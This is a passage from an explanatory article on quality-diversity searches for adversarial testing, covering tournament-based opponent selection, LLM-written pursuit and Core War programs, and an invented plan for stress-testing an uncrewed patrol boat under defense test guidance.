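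The battle game would have to change in several ways before its results could apply to real forces. Every unit knows the exact position and health of everything within 15 meters, and the rules include no jamming, supply problems or faulty sensors. The two armies are also identical, while a drone and an air-defense post have different abilities and goals. Anne and colleagues expect that a contest between unlike sides could become lopsided, with one side too weak to push the other to improve. The two sides in the card game had different cards, but the researchers chose pairs of classes known to be balanced.

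The hand-written vocabulary limits the search in another way. Evolution can combine the actions and conditions in any order, but it can't invent new ones. For example, an army can move away from an enemy, but it can't remember where it last saw one unless it marks the spot as its target. If the vocabulary lacks an action that real opponents use, evolution will never bring it into the archive, and no empty cell will show the tester that it is missing.

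The map of Parabellum's battles keeps only about a third of the variation, though this is more than the wrestling map keeps. Two battles in the same cell may therefore look quite different on video. The coverage of such a map also doesn't show which army the variety came from. A hundred different Red armies against one passive Blue army could fill as many cells as ten good armies on each side.

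## Pursuers and evaders: judging which set of adversaries is better

The battle experiments showed that an adversary's score and behavior depend on its opponent. This makes it hard to tell which of two sets of adversaries is better. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne and colleagues propose six measures for comparing sets of adversaries, all calculated from one large tournament. They also use a smaller tournament during the search to choose better opponents.

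They define an adversarial QD problem as a tuple $(S_{\text{Red}}, S_{\text{Blue}}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{B})$. The first two entries are the sets of all possible candidates for each side. The fitness function $\mathcal{F}$ takes one candidate from each side and returns two scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The behavior function $\mathcal{B}$ takes the same pair and returns a single descriptor of $m$ numbers:

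$$\mathcal{F}(s_{\text{red}}, s_{\text{blue}}) = (f_{\text{red}}, f_{\text{blue}}), \quad f_{\text{red}} + f_{\text{blue}} = 1, \qquad \mathcal{B}(s_{\text{red}}, s_{\text{blue}}) = b \in \mathbb{R}^m .$$

Fitness and behavior are properties of the pair, rather than of a single candidate as in the ordinary QD problem. The definition also requires one side to gain exactly what the other loses, so if two robots can destroy each other, the tester has to decide how to divide the score for that outcome between them.

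### Three intruders and three guards

Suppose three intruders each face the three guards from the earlier example. Guard A loses track of intruders that take winding paths, B is slow, and C hardly moves. The table shows the intruder's score, and the guard gets the remainder.

| Intruder | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C | Ranking vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | (−1, 0, 1) |
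| Slower sprinter | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Winder | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | (0, −1, 1) |

The ranking vector orders the guards by how well the intruder does against them, from −1 for the hardest guard to 1 for the easiest. Both sprinters find A hardest and C easiest, so they pose the same challenge, although all their scores differ. The winder finds B hardest, so it poses a different challenge. Average scores would not show this, since the sprinter's (0.57) is closer to the winder's (0.60) than to the slower sprinter's (0.43). Anne and colleagues took the idea from Enhanced POET, a successor to POET that compares obstacle courses by how the walkers rank on them.

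### Six measures from one tournament

A score above 0.5 counts as a win. The last column shows the values for the three intruders as a set.

| Measure | Calculation | What it tells a tester | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of opponents that the best single attacker beats | Whether one attacker threatens most defenders | 67% |
| Elo score | The set's highest Elo rating, as a rank among all attackers in the tournament | Whether any attacker beats strong defenders | needs rival sets |
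| Robustness | Highest worst-case score of any single attacker | Whether some attacker has no weakness | 0.3 |
| Coverage | Share of all clusters of ranking vectors that the set reaches | How many kinds of challenge it poses | 2 clusters |
| Expertise | The set's best score against the defender it finds hardest | Whether it has an answer to every defender | 0.6 |
| Adversarial QD-score | Fewest defenders needed for every attacker to lose at least once | How many different defenses it takes to counter the set | 2 |

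Robustness and expertise use the same scores in opposite order:

$$\text{robustness} = \max_{s}\,\min_{o}\, f_{s,o}, \qquad \text{expertise} = \min_{o}\,\max_{s}\, f_{s,o},$$

where $s$ runs over the attackers in the set and $o$ over all opponents. Robustness assumes that someone must choose the attacker before knowing the defender, while expertise allows the choice afterwards. In the example, every intruder has a guard against which it scores 0.3 or less, but for every guard there is an intruder that scores at least 0.6. Without the winder, expertise falls to 0.2, and guard A alone defeats both remaining intruders. Dropping the slower sprinter changes neither robustness, expertise nor the adversarial QD-score.

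If there is only one defender, robustness and expertise both equal the best score against it. The distinction matters when the defense may change or when several versions of it are in use.

### Four ways to choose the next opponents

Anne and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the group of fixed opponents for each generation of GAME, the algorithm from the battle experiments:

- Behavior is the original method, which takes the fittest elite from each group with similar video descriptors.
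- Random picks elites at random.
- Ranking first makes every elite play all the previous fixed opponents. It then groups the elites by ranking vector and takes the one with the highest average score from each group.
- Pareto uses the same games but treats the score against each opponent as a separate objective. It favors elites on the Pareto front.

In the example, both Ranking and Pareto would keep the sprinter and the winder and drop the slower sprinter. If the slower sprinter scored 0.95 against guard C, Pareto would keep it as the best intruder against C, while Ranking would still group it with the other sprinter. Ranking would also keep an intruder that scores 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 against A, B and C, because it would be the only one whose lowest score is against C. Pareto would place that intruder behind the others because the sprinter scores higher against every guard.

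In the extra tournament, 1,000 elites each play 50 fixed opponents, which adds 50,000 games per generation to the 100,000 used for the search. To keep the comparison fair, Anne and colleagues gave Behavior and Random an extra 50,000 search games per generation, so every run used 1.5 million games over ten generations.

### Results in three games

They ran each method 20 times on each of three games, with small neural networks as the players:

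- In Pong, each side moves a paddle, and its score is its share of the points. A game without points is a tie.
- In cat-and-mouse, the cat moves at 2 meters per second but can't turn in a circle with a radius below 1 meter. The mouse is half as fast and can turn instantly. The cat has five seconds to catch it, and scores more for catching it sooner.
- In pursuers-and-evaders, two pursuers chase two evaders at equal speed in a walled arena with a round obstacle in the middle. The pursuers win only if they catch both within five seconds.

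Afterwards, the final groups from all methods and runs played one another, with 4,000 players per side and 16 million games for each problem. The table shows the median win rate in percent, with the first and third quartiles in brackets. The quartiles show the spread across runs and are not confidence intervals.

| Side | Ranking | Pareto | Behavior | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 59.8 (58.4–60.8) | 59.9 (58.0–61.3) | 53.8 (52.7–54.8) | 54.0 (49.8–55.1) |
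| Pong, right | 64.1 (62.5–65.9) | 61.7 (60.8–63.1) | 57.5 (55.9–60.2) | 58.3 (57.0–59.7) |
| Cat | 56.7 (51.0–60.6) | 52.6 (48.4–59.3) | 42.0 (36.4–46.8) | 39.5 (35.1–44.7) |
| Mouse | 87.4 (86.5–88.4) | 87.7 (87.3–88.3) | 85.2 (84.9–85.7) | 85.3 (84.7–85.7) |
| Pursuers | 48.0 (46.0–50.1) | 45.2 (42.1–46.0) | 37.5 (36.2–41.2) | 41.5 (37.7–43.1) |
| Evaders | 91.9 (91.0–92.4) | 90.9 (89.7–92.0) | 90.6 (89.0–91.1) | 89.1 (88.3–90.2) |

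Ranking produced clearly stronger Pong players, cats and pursuers than Behavior or Random did. The differences are small for the mice and evaders, which win most of their games whichever method produced them.

The largest gain was in expertise. The cats' median was 0.81 (0.75–0.82) with Ranking, 0.60 (0.50–0.64) with Pareto, 0.47 (0.45–0.48) with Behavior and 0.48 (0.48–0.49) with Random. A score of 0.81 means catching the mouse after about 1.9 seconds, so a typical Ranking group had a cat that could quickly catch even the hardest mouse. A typical Behavior group faced at least one mouse that none of its 50 cats could catch. The pursuers' expertise was also highest with Ranking, at 0.58, but it varied a lot between runs (0.49–0.76). In at least a quarter of the Ranking runs, at least one pair of evaders escaped every pursuer in the group.

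The Behavior method was not significantly better than Random. The armies in the battle experiments evolved with it, so they might have become stronger with opponents chosen by a tournament.

### Higher quality, but not always more variety

Anne and colleagues conclude in their abstract that tournament-informed selection leads to higher adversarial quality and diversity. The win rates support the claim about quality. The evidence on diversity is mixed when measured by coverage, the only one of the six measures that ignores quality. The table again shows medians in percent, with quartiles.

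| Side | Ranking | Pareto | Behavior | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 40 (34–42) | 46 (42–48) | 54 (50–56) | 52 (49.5–54.5) |
| Pong, right | 49 (44–54) | 46 (42–48) | 44 (43.5–51) | 46 (44–50) |
| Cat | 58 (56–62.5) | 56 (50–58.5) | 48 (46–52) | 55 (51.5–58) |
| Mouse | 62 (58–64) | 52 (48–56.5) | 47 (40–48.5) | 53 (50–58) |
| Pursuers | 52 (47.5–56) | 44 (40–48.5) | 54 (50–58) | 55 (54–60) |
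| Evaders | 55 (50–58) | 42 (37.5–46) | 49 (47.5–56) | 56 (52–60) |

Random had the highest coverage on both sides of pursuers-and-evaders, though its lead over Ranking was small. Behavior had a larger lead on the left side of Pong. The researchers report that Ranking had the highest coverage in four of the six comparisons, but the medians show three. They may have counted the near tie among the evaders as a win for Ranking. If anything, coverage should favor Ranking, because it counts clusters of ranking vectors, which Ranking also uses to select. In a second tournament, the researchers used Ranking to pick the final group for every method, and Random still led in pursuers-and-evaders, with 56 and 58 percent compared with 50 and 53.

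Coverage is also unstable. Anne and colleagues added a fifth method, which keeps Ranking but replaces GAME's growing archive with another type. In the new tournament, Ranking's coverage on the right side of Pong fell from 49 to 42 percent and Behavior's rose from 44 to 49, which reversed their order. The clusters depend on every player in the tournament, so a coverage figure means little outside it. The fifth method improved coverage among the cats and pursuers but lowered the win rates in Pong and among the evaders.

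The claim about diversity therefore rests on expertise and the adversarial QD-score, which count variety only if it helps to beat someone. That kind of variety is arguably more useful for testing. Random's pursuers had slightly higher coverage than Ranking's, but in most runs at least one pair of evaders escaped all of Random's pursuers. The adversarial QD-scores were low everywhere, with medians of at most 3, so three well-chosen opponents were typically enough to beat each of 50 players at least once. Anne and colleagues take this as a sign that the games, or the small networks that play them, allow few different winning strategies. They leave testing Ranking on richer problems to future work.

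### Pursuers and evaders written in Python

A neural network that wins a chase doesn't reveal how it decides where to turn. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, instead had a language model, GPT-4o, write the players as Python programs. Their game, Car Tag, is another version of the pursuit problem behind cat-and-mouse, on an unbounded plane. Their main method, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, starts with one simple human-written program per side and repeats these steps until each side has produced 250:

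1. Show the language model a pursuer, an evader, the result of their match and a few similar programs, and ask for a program that differs from all of them.
2. Have the model correct the new program until it runs and passes a set of tests.
3. Convert the code into 64 numbers with a text-embedding network, which gives similar texts similar numbers, and find the closest programs in the archive.
4. Ask the language model whether the new program is really new. If so, add it to the archive. Otherwise it replaces its closest neighbor, but only if it performs better.

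The tester therefore needs neither a grid nor descriptors, but has to rely on the language model's judgment of what is new.

Dharna and colleagues scored each program in matches of 100 games with random starting positions. The opponents were human-written programs, plus the three best programs and 15 random ones from each search. This makes the scores comparable, but most of the opponents came from the same language model, so the scores are a weak test of performance against unfamiliar opponents. In a separate tournament of champions, the method's best pursuer did as well as or better than two human-designed pursuers, and its best evader matched a human-designed one. The differences between the champions were not statistically significant. With only three runs per method, the lead in QD-score was significant for the evaders but inconclusive for the pursuers.

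Much of the success may come from GPT-4o's training data. A control that prompted the model for new programs without giving it any results also produced strong pursuers, and Dharna and colleagues suspect that the training data included pursuit methods from textbooks and published code. Random changes to the code made almost no progress. No program ran after general text edits, and although about half ran with hand-designed types of edit, they filled only four of 625 cells for the pursuers and two for the evaders after 100,000 iterations.

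These cells group programs by their code, so two programs that behave alike can count as different. For example, one published pursuer heads for the evader with some random steering added, and the human-written starting program heads straight for it, but their code looks quite different.

### Digital Red Queen and opponents it had never seen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had many human-written opponents for a stricter test in *Digital Red Queen*. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs share a circular memory, here of 8,000 cells, and try to make one another crash until only the winner is still running. A program can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself elsewhere or scan for enemies.

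In each round of the method, MAP-Elites searches for a program that does well in a battle against the champions of all earlier rounds, and GPT-4.1 mini makes the changes to the code. The descriptors are the number of parallel processes a program starts and how much of the memory it uses. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search produced weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

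The search first ran for a single round against each of 294 human programs separately. For 96.3 percent of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied, but a single evolved program won or tied against only 27.9 percent on average. The collection did well because the search had trained one program against each opponent, so the 96.3 percent does not estimate how it would do against new ones. Without evolution, a program that the language model wrote in one attempt defeated only 1.7 percent of the human programs.

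Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human programs and tested the champions against 317 unfamiliar human programs. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of these opponents. One program defeated 80 percent and tied with another 4 percent. Playing against all previous champions instead of only the latest one reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among three programs by 77 percent.

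The champions of different runs also became more alike in which human programs they did well and badly against, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend is weak and shows only across many runs, but it is a drawback for a tester who wants different adversaries. Selecting for a program that beats everyone favors one general strategy, which different runs implement in different code. The trend also confirms that variety in code is a poor measure of variety in behavior.

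### Four language models instead of one

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) uses several language models to try to get more variety. It runs four copies of the Digital Red Queen search in parallel, each with a different model. After every round, the copies exchange champions, which serve as new opponents and as programs to modify further. The paper compares this setup with four copies that all use the same model and with a single search, giving each setup about the same number of model calls. The table shows the highest share of held-out human programs that a champion beat or tied, averaged over runs, with standard deviations.

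| Language model | Single search | Four with the same model | Four with different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 ± 0.035 | 0.825 ± 0.106 | 0.850 ± 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.750 ± 0.000 | 0.725 ± 0.029 | 0.767 ± 0.076 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.700 ± 0.000 | 0.767 ± 0.076 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 ± 0.141 | 0.538 ± 0.063 | 0.700 ± 0.050 |

The group of different models did best in every row, but there were few runs and the ranges often overlap. Donaghy and Rastogi credit the diversity of the models, but the weaker models may simply have benefited from the stronger ones' champions. The gain over four copies of the same model was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest. Four copies of Sonnet also did better than any of the other three models did in the mixed group.

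The combined archive of the four different models filled 80.6 percent of the cells, compared with 63.0 percent for a single search and 59.0 percent for four copies of one model. These percentages are better evidence of variety than the QD-scores, which were 45.90, 20.46 and 29.85 respectively. A figure caption in the paper contradicts those scores by giving the highest QD-score to the four copies of one model. The programs in the three setups also fought different opponents, so their QD-scores are not strictly comparable. Core War's fitness formula divides as many points as there are programs in the battle, so a search that receives extra opponents from its partners can reach higher scores for that reason alone.

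### What an analyst can learn from the code

An analyst can work out an adversary's rule from a readable program instead of guessing it from replays. One of the published Car Tag evaders places an imaginary obstacle near itself and steers away from both the obstacle and the pursuer. Because the formulas always put the obstacle at the same angle, the evader simply runs at about 67 degrees from the direction directly away from the pursuer, always to the same side. This makes sense against a pursuer that turns badly, but a pursuer programmed with the rule can aim for where the evader will be.

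The analyst has to read the code, not just the explanations in it. One published pursuer tries out possible moves in a small internal simulation. According to a comment in the code, it assumes that the evader keeps its heading, but the code uses the pursuer's heading, so the program plans for an evader that runs parallel to the pursuer. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the comments the language model wrote in their Core War programs may not be factual.

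An adversary's code can also help predict its strength before any simulation. Kumar and colleagues converted their programs into lists of numbers with a text-embedding network and fitted a linear model to them. The model explained 46 percent of the variation in how many human-written programs each of their programs beat or tied. This is too imprecise to replace the battles, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that such a predictor could filter out weak candidates first, much as the surrogate did for the robot-arm scenarios.

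## What it would take to test a military system this way

The pursuers, evaders and Core War programs existed only in games. A search for adversaries of a real military vehicle would have to fit into official test procedures, use a simulated environment that resembles the vehicle's surroundings, and end with a few live trials.

### What official test guidance covers

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which checks whether a system can do its job in realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in general, which takes place while engineers are still working on the system. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan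 and Sparrow, 2025) covers topics including AI development, synthetic data and model visibility.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer to the searches described so far. Its guidance on adversarial testing recommends probing a system with simulated enemy forces and a variety of attacks. Its guidance on "automated outlier search and boundary testing" recommends looking for conditions where performance changes quickly, and lists RAPT as one of three tools. Neither mentions quality-diversity algorithms, novelty search or MAP-Elites.

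The Department of Defense advises testers to start with large batches of cheap simulations, use the results to choose conditions for a few accurate but expensive tests, and correct the simulation models if the test results differ from the simulated ones. A QD search could be part of the first stage.

However, testers would have to be careful with the word "coverage", which in the guidebook means the range of operating conditions under which testers understand the system. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. In a QD archive, 100 percent coverage means only that every cell is filled, and the archive may sort scenarios by just two of the conditions that matter.

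### A defense study that evolved useful swarms

Defense researchers have already used MAP-Elites to evolve a repertoire of useful behaviors for a swarm of drones, rather than to test a system (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020, *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*). The paper lists three of the four researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the fourth at the Naval Postgraduate School in the United States.

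The simulated drones simultaneously survey an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter. Each drone moves as if forces were pulling it toward or pushing it away from its six nearest neighbors, the least visited square nearby and the estimated position of the transmitter. The search sets the 32 numbers that define these forces. The three descriptors measure how well the swarm does each task. The objective favors controllers with weaker forces, which should avoid sudden acceleration and save battery power.

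Each run tested 40,000 controllers and filled an average of 2,031 of the archive's 10,000 cells, or 20.3 percent. An operator could, for example, choose an archived behavior that favors communication over surveillance and switch to another during the flight. The simulated swarms managed such switches after reorganizing for a short period.

The swarm faces no opponent in these simulations, and the search looks for useful behaviors, not failures. The study therefore shows that MAP-Elites can map what a simulated drone swarm can do, but not that it can find the faults of a military system. Testers can still learn from the study how much computing it used and how much chance can distort an archive.

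### Choosing descriptors for a patrol boat

Suppose a navy wants to test an uncrewed patrol boat that must keep intruders out of a harbor. This invented example leaves out real tactics. The test team has to decide who chooses the descriptors, which behaviors the simulated intruders can have, what counts as a failure, how many simulations it can run, and which elites to test in live trials.

The team might sort intruders into 500 cells, using 20 ranges of average speed and 25 ranges of how winding their route is. The boat's developers should have a say in choosing these measures because they know how the software works, but they may think mainly of the conditions they designed it for. Experienced harbor crews know which kinds of approach are hard to handle, but not where the software is weak. An independent test team has less of a stake in the result. The Department of Defense similarly recommends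 government-owned simulators to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

If each of the three groups proposes two descriptors, the team should give each pair its own archive. Three archives of 500 cells have 1,500 cells in total, while a single grid of all six descriptors at the same resolution would have 500 × 500 × 500, or 125 million. But separate archives don't show how descriptors from different pairs combine.

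A hazard analysis can suggest further descriptors. The Department of Defense recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which experts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls each part of the system, and look for control actions that would be unsafe if they came too early, too late or not at all. One team used it before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues. A team analyzing the patrol boat might identify "gives up the pursuit too early" as a hazard and then use the length of the pursuit as a descriptor.

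A search can also exploit a badly chosen descriptor. Engebraaten and colleagues first used the average number of visits to each square of the area to measure how well a swarm explored. Some swarms scored high by moving back and forth between two squares, so the researchers switched to the median, which stays at zero until the swarm has visited at least half of the squares. The patrol boat's testers could have the same problem if they measured how winding a route is by counting turns, because an intruder that wiggles in one place would get a high count. Replaying a few elites from each part of the archive would expose this.

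### What the simulated intruders can do

As in the battle game, the encoding, or the way numbers or rules describe an intruder, limits what the search can find. If the testers provide no action for waiting, the archive will never contain an intruder that stops and waits.

The swarm study has a similar limit. Engebraaten and colleagues note that their controllers produce fluid movements but are less suitable for fixed formations. The controllers also have no memory, so a drone can't carry out a plan in stages. If the archive contains no fixed formations, that therefore doesn't mean the drones can't fly them.

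The limits on each number matter too. After flight tests with real drones, the researchers lowered the maximum acceleration in the simulator and narrowed the ranges of some controller settings, because the earlier settings would have made real drones oscillate. If the patrol boat's testers let intruders turn or accelerate faster than any real craft, the archive will fill with attacks nobody can carry out. If they set the limits too low, they will miss attacks by craft that are better than expected. They could run the search once with the limits of known craft and once with wider limits, and keep the archives separate.

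### What counts as a failure

The defending boat fails if an intruder crosses a line at the harbor entrance, or if the boat stops harmless vessels or comes dangerously close to them. If testers checked only for intruders, a boat could pass by blocking all traffic. Each kind of failure needs its own search, because a single combined score would force the team to decide in advance how many blocked fishing boats are as bad as one intruder. The Department of Defense warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, so the team may find that nobody has specified a minimum safe distance from other vessels.

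Some intruders will succeed against any boat, for instance because they start just in front of the line. Testers can exclude these by limiting the starting positions or, as MADRID did for football, by checking whether another controller would have stopped the intruder from the same position.

The score also has to improve as intruders get closer to succeeding. Suppose the team runs each intruder 20 times and scores it by the share of runs in which it crosses the line. Most early intruders will score zero, so the team could rank those by their average distance to the line, much as adaptive stress testing uses the distance to a pedestrian. Twenty runs also can't rule out much, since an intruder that succeeds 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of failing all 20.

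### The cost of a million simulations

Suppose the team wants an average of 100 candidates for each of the 500 cells, with 20 runs per candidate and 30 seconds of computing per run:

$$500 \times 100 \times 20 \times 30\ \text{s} = 30{,}000{,}000\ \text{s}$$

This is about 347 days on one processor, or 8.3 hours on 1,000 processors if the work divides evenly. A third descriptor with ten ranges would raise the time on 1,000 processors to 83 hours.

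The swarm study needed a similar amount of computation. Evolving one archive took Engebraaten and colleagues about 16 hours on 132 processor threads. If that figure assumes their usual five runs per controller, each run took about 38 seconds of processor time. Their simulator treated each drone as a moving point, so a simulator with realistic waves and sensors could well be slower.

The patrol boat's own software may be the bottleneck. The Department of Defense advises testers to run the real software in the simulator where practical, but notes that some decision-making software works properly only in real time. If an encounter lasts 20 minutes and the simulator can't speed it up, the same million runs would take 38 years on one processor or two weeks on 1,000. The department also warns that the navy may have to negotiate access to the software in the contract.

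A learned surrogate, as in the box-labeling study, could reduce the number of simulations, and so could dropping unpromising candidates early. Suppose the team runs every intruder twice and does the other 18 runs only if at least one of the first two succeeds. If every candidate had a true success rate of 10 percent, 19 percent would get the full 20 runs, and the total would fall from 1,000,000 runs to 271,000. But the search would lose some good intruders, since one that succeeds half the time has a 25 percent chance of failing both of its first runs.

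### Lucky intruders

Running each candidate only once would cut the cost by 95 percent, but it would make the archive almost meaningless. Suppose 20 candidates land in the same cell and each truly succeeds 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in its single run is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88 .$$

MAP-Elites would then record that intruder as having a 100% success rate. No later candidate can beat a perfect score, so the lucky intruder would stay in the cell. If all 500 cells were like this, about 439 of them would appear to contain a perfect attack, although every intruder fails nine times out of ten.

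Running each candidate 20 times helps a lot but doesn't remove the problem, because the archive still keeps the luckiest result. If 100 candidates each have a true success rate of 10 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will succeed in 5 or more of its 20 runs. The elite would then appear to succeed at least 25 percent of the time.

Chance can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. In the swarm study, the objective depended only on the controller's settings, so it had no noise, but the three descriptors varied from run to run. Engebraaten and colleagues evolved archives with 1, 5 or 10 runs per controller, then ran each stored controller another 100 times and re-sorted the controllers by their average behavior.

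| Runs per controller during the search | Filled cells | Filled cells after 100 new runs per controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 (23.8%) |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 (37.0%) |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 (40.4%) |

The archive from single runs looked by far the largest, but after the new runs all three were about the same size. Many controllers that had seemed different behaved alike on average and ended up in the same cell. More runs during the search therefore made the archive's size less misleading, but only slightly increased the number of distinct behaviors that remained. The comparison somewhat understates all three archives, because the researchers didn't continue the search afterwards to refill the empty cells.

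The simplest remedy for the patrol boat is to test the elites again after the search and discard the old scores. The new runs need new random seeds, as in the battle game. Testing each of 500 elites 200 more times adds 100,000 runs, which take 50 minutes on 1,000 processors. If an intruder truly succeeds 10 percent of the time, its measured success rate will then usually be within about 4 percentage points of the truth.

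Retesting at the end can't bring back good candidates that lost their place to lucky ones. Engebraaten and colleagues suggest retesting elites during the search after they have spent some time in the archive, or giving them a limited lifetime. They also cite a 2019 method by Justesen, Risi and Mouret that adapts MAP-Elites to noisy problems through adaptive sampling, where the number of runs for each candidate depends on the results so far. For example, the patrol boat's testers could rerun an elite each time a new candidate challenges it, and replace it only if the challenger is still ahead after the same number of runs. A lucky elite would then lose its advantage as its average fell toward the true value. Keeping two or three candidates per cell would also help, since the search could fall back on the others when an elite turns out to be weak.

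### From failing cells to a failure rate

Even an archive without any noise doesn't show how often the boat will fail. The failure rate depends on how often the boat meets each kind of intruder:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of expected encounters that belong to cell $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of those encounters in which the boat fails. The archive provides neither number, since the search ignores how common an intruder is and keeps only the most successful one in each cell.

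The table compares two invented boats with 100 cells each. Each boat is assumed to fail in half of its encounters in the failing cells and in none elsewhere.

| | Cells with failures | Share of encounters in those cells | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 40 of 100 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Boat B | 2 of 100 | 20% | 10% |

Boat A has 20 times as many failing cells but fails 200 times less often. To estimate the real failure rate, the team would have to find out how often each kind of encounter occurs, then simulate randomly chosen encounters from each cell instead of elites.

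This calculation works best for harmless traffic, such as a ferry that confuses the boat, because ferries don't change their routes to exploit its weaknesses. A hostile intruder might find one of Boat A's 40 failing cells and use it repeatedly. Nearly all hostile encounters could then fall in that cell, and the estimate of 0.1 percent would no longer hold. The team should therefore report an expected failure rate for ordinary traffic and, for hostile intruders, a list of the most reliable attacks.

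### Which elites go to live trial

Suppose the range allows 12 live runs. Before choosing which elites to run, the team should retest them all, replay the ones that still succeed, and group those by cause, because many of the 12 highest-scoring elites may exploit the same fault. Grouping them takes human judgment, as it did with TiZero's weaknesses.

Picking the most unusual elites is risky too. Engebraaten and colleagues chose 16 controllers from the edge of their archive, expecting these to be the most varied. When they ran selected controllers 1,000 times each, the archived results of those at the edge were often extreme compared with the same controller's other runs. These controllers had probably reached their cells partly by luck, and most new runs would put them elsewhere.

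The team can learn the most from a few live runs by testing elites that succeed reliably in simulation. If an intruder succeeds 90 percent of the time in an accurate simulator, the chance that three live runs all fail is only 1 in 1,000, so three failures would be strong evidence that the simulator is wrong. If it succeeds only 30 percent of the time, three failures have a 34 percent chance even with a perfect simulator, so the team would learn very little from them. The 12 runs could therefore cover three faults, with one reliable elite run three times for each, plus three runs in which the simulator predicts that the boat will stop the intruder.

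The live runs show whether the simulator can be trusted, because the team knows the outcome only in the simulator. They are useful for this even though they seem to conflict with the Department of Defense's advice that tests yield little useful evidence if testers already know that the AI will fail or easily succeed. After these runs, it would be better to test pairs of scenarios close to a performance boundary, like the ones RAPT selects.

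A remotely controlled craft can play the intruder so that nobody on board is at risk. The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, a separate monitor that takes control if the tested vehicle leaves preset safety limits. The monitor may step in before the intruder reaches the line, so the team must decide beforehand how to count such a run.

If a live result contradicts the simulation, the team has to correct the simulator and rerun the elites. After the developers repair a fault, rerunning the archive is a quick check that old attacks no longer work, but the team needs a new search before it can clear the repaired boat.

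### Failures the archive misses

The archive can lose a fault that its descriptors don't capture, as with the guard robot's blind spot. Suppose the boat's camera fails in low sun. An archive that sorts only by speed and route may replace this fault with another, even if the simulator varies the sun's position. If the simulator always has the sun overhead, the search can't find the fault at all.

The team can reduce the first problem by saving a summary of every run, not just the elites. At one kilobyte per run, a million runs take up about a gigabyte. Analysts can later sort the saved runs into a new archive by the sun's position, or any other recorded quantity, without rerunning the simulations. The new archive will have gaps because the search wasn't trying to vary that quantity, but a cluster of failures in low sun could still show up and justify another search. For conditions the simulator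 leaves out, the team depends on hazard analysis, live tests and experience with the boat in service.

A second objection is that failures in the simulator may not happen at sea. The Department of Defense calls this mismatch the "reality gap" and says simulators can miss real-world uncertainty and interactions. If a failure occurs only in the simulator, the team wastes some live runs and learns where the simulator needs correcting. It is more serious if the real boat has a fault that the simulated boat lacks, because the archive will not include that fault and live trials chosen from the archive are unlikely to reveal it. This is a reason to spend part of the live budget on ordinary missions chosen independently of the search. The department also expects testing to continue after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are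 very rare.

The department also warns that assumptions about an adversary's behavior may not match real threats. A QD search relies less on testers' predictions of an opponent's choices, but its encoding still depends on their assumptions about the opponent's capabilities. When opponents get new equipment, the team has to update the encoding and search again.

### Protecting the archive

A successful search produces a catalog of ways to defeat the boat, sorted by type and tested for reliability. The Department of Defense lists insight into likely enemy tactics as a benefit of adversarial testing, but an enemy who obtained the catalog could use it too. The catalog would also be easy to copy because the file would be small. Engebraaten and colleagues calculate that one megabyte can hold more than 8,000 of their swarm behaviors. At the same size per behavior, 500 intruders would fit in about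 64 kilobytes, less than most photographs.

The faults exist whether or not the search finds them, so an opponent could in principle find them too. Doing so would take the boat's software or a good imitation of it, a suitable simulator and a lot of computing time, but an opponent who had the archive would need none of these. The navy should therefore protect the archive at least as carefully as it protects a list of known, unrepaired security flaws in the boat's software. The simulator with the boat's software inside it needs the same protection, since anyone who has it can rebuild the archive within hours.

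Secrecy makes the archive less useful, because developers can't repair a fault they aren't allowed to see. The test team could give developers replays of the faults they are working on and keep the full set of intruders to itself. Officials who decide whether to buy the boat may need only the number of distinct faults, how serious they are and which ones remain. Even a heatmap without the intruders' parameters reveals a lot, since it shows which speeds and routes work. The archive can still do harm after a repair if other boats run the old software or share the faulty component.
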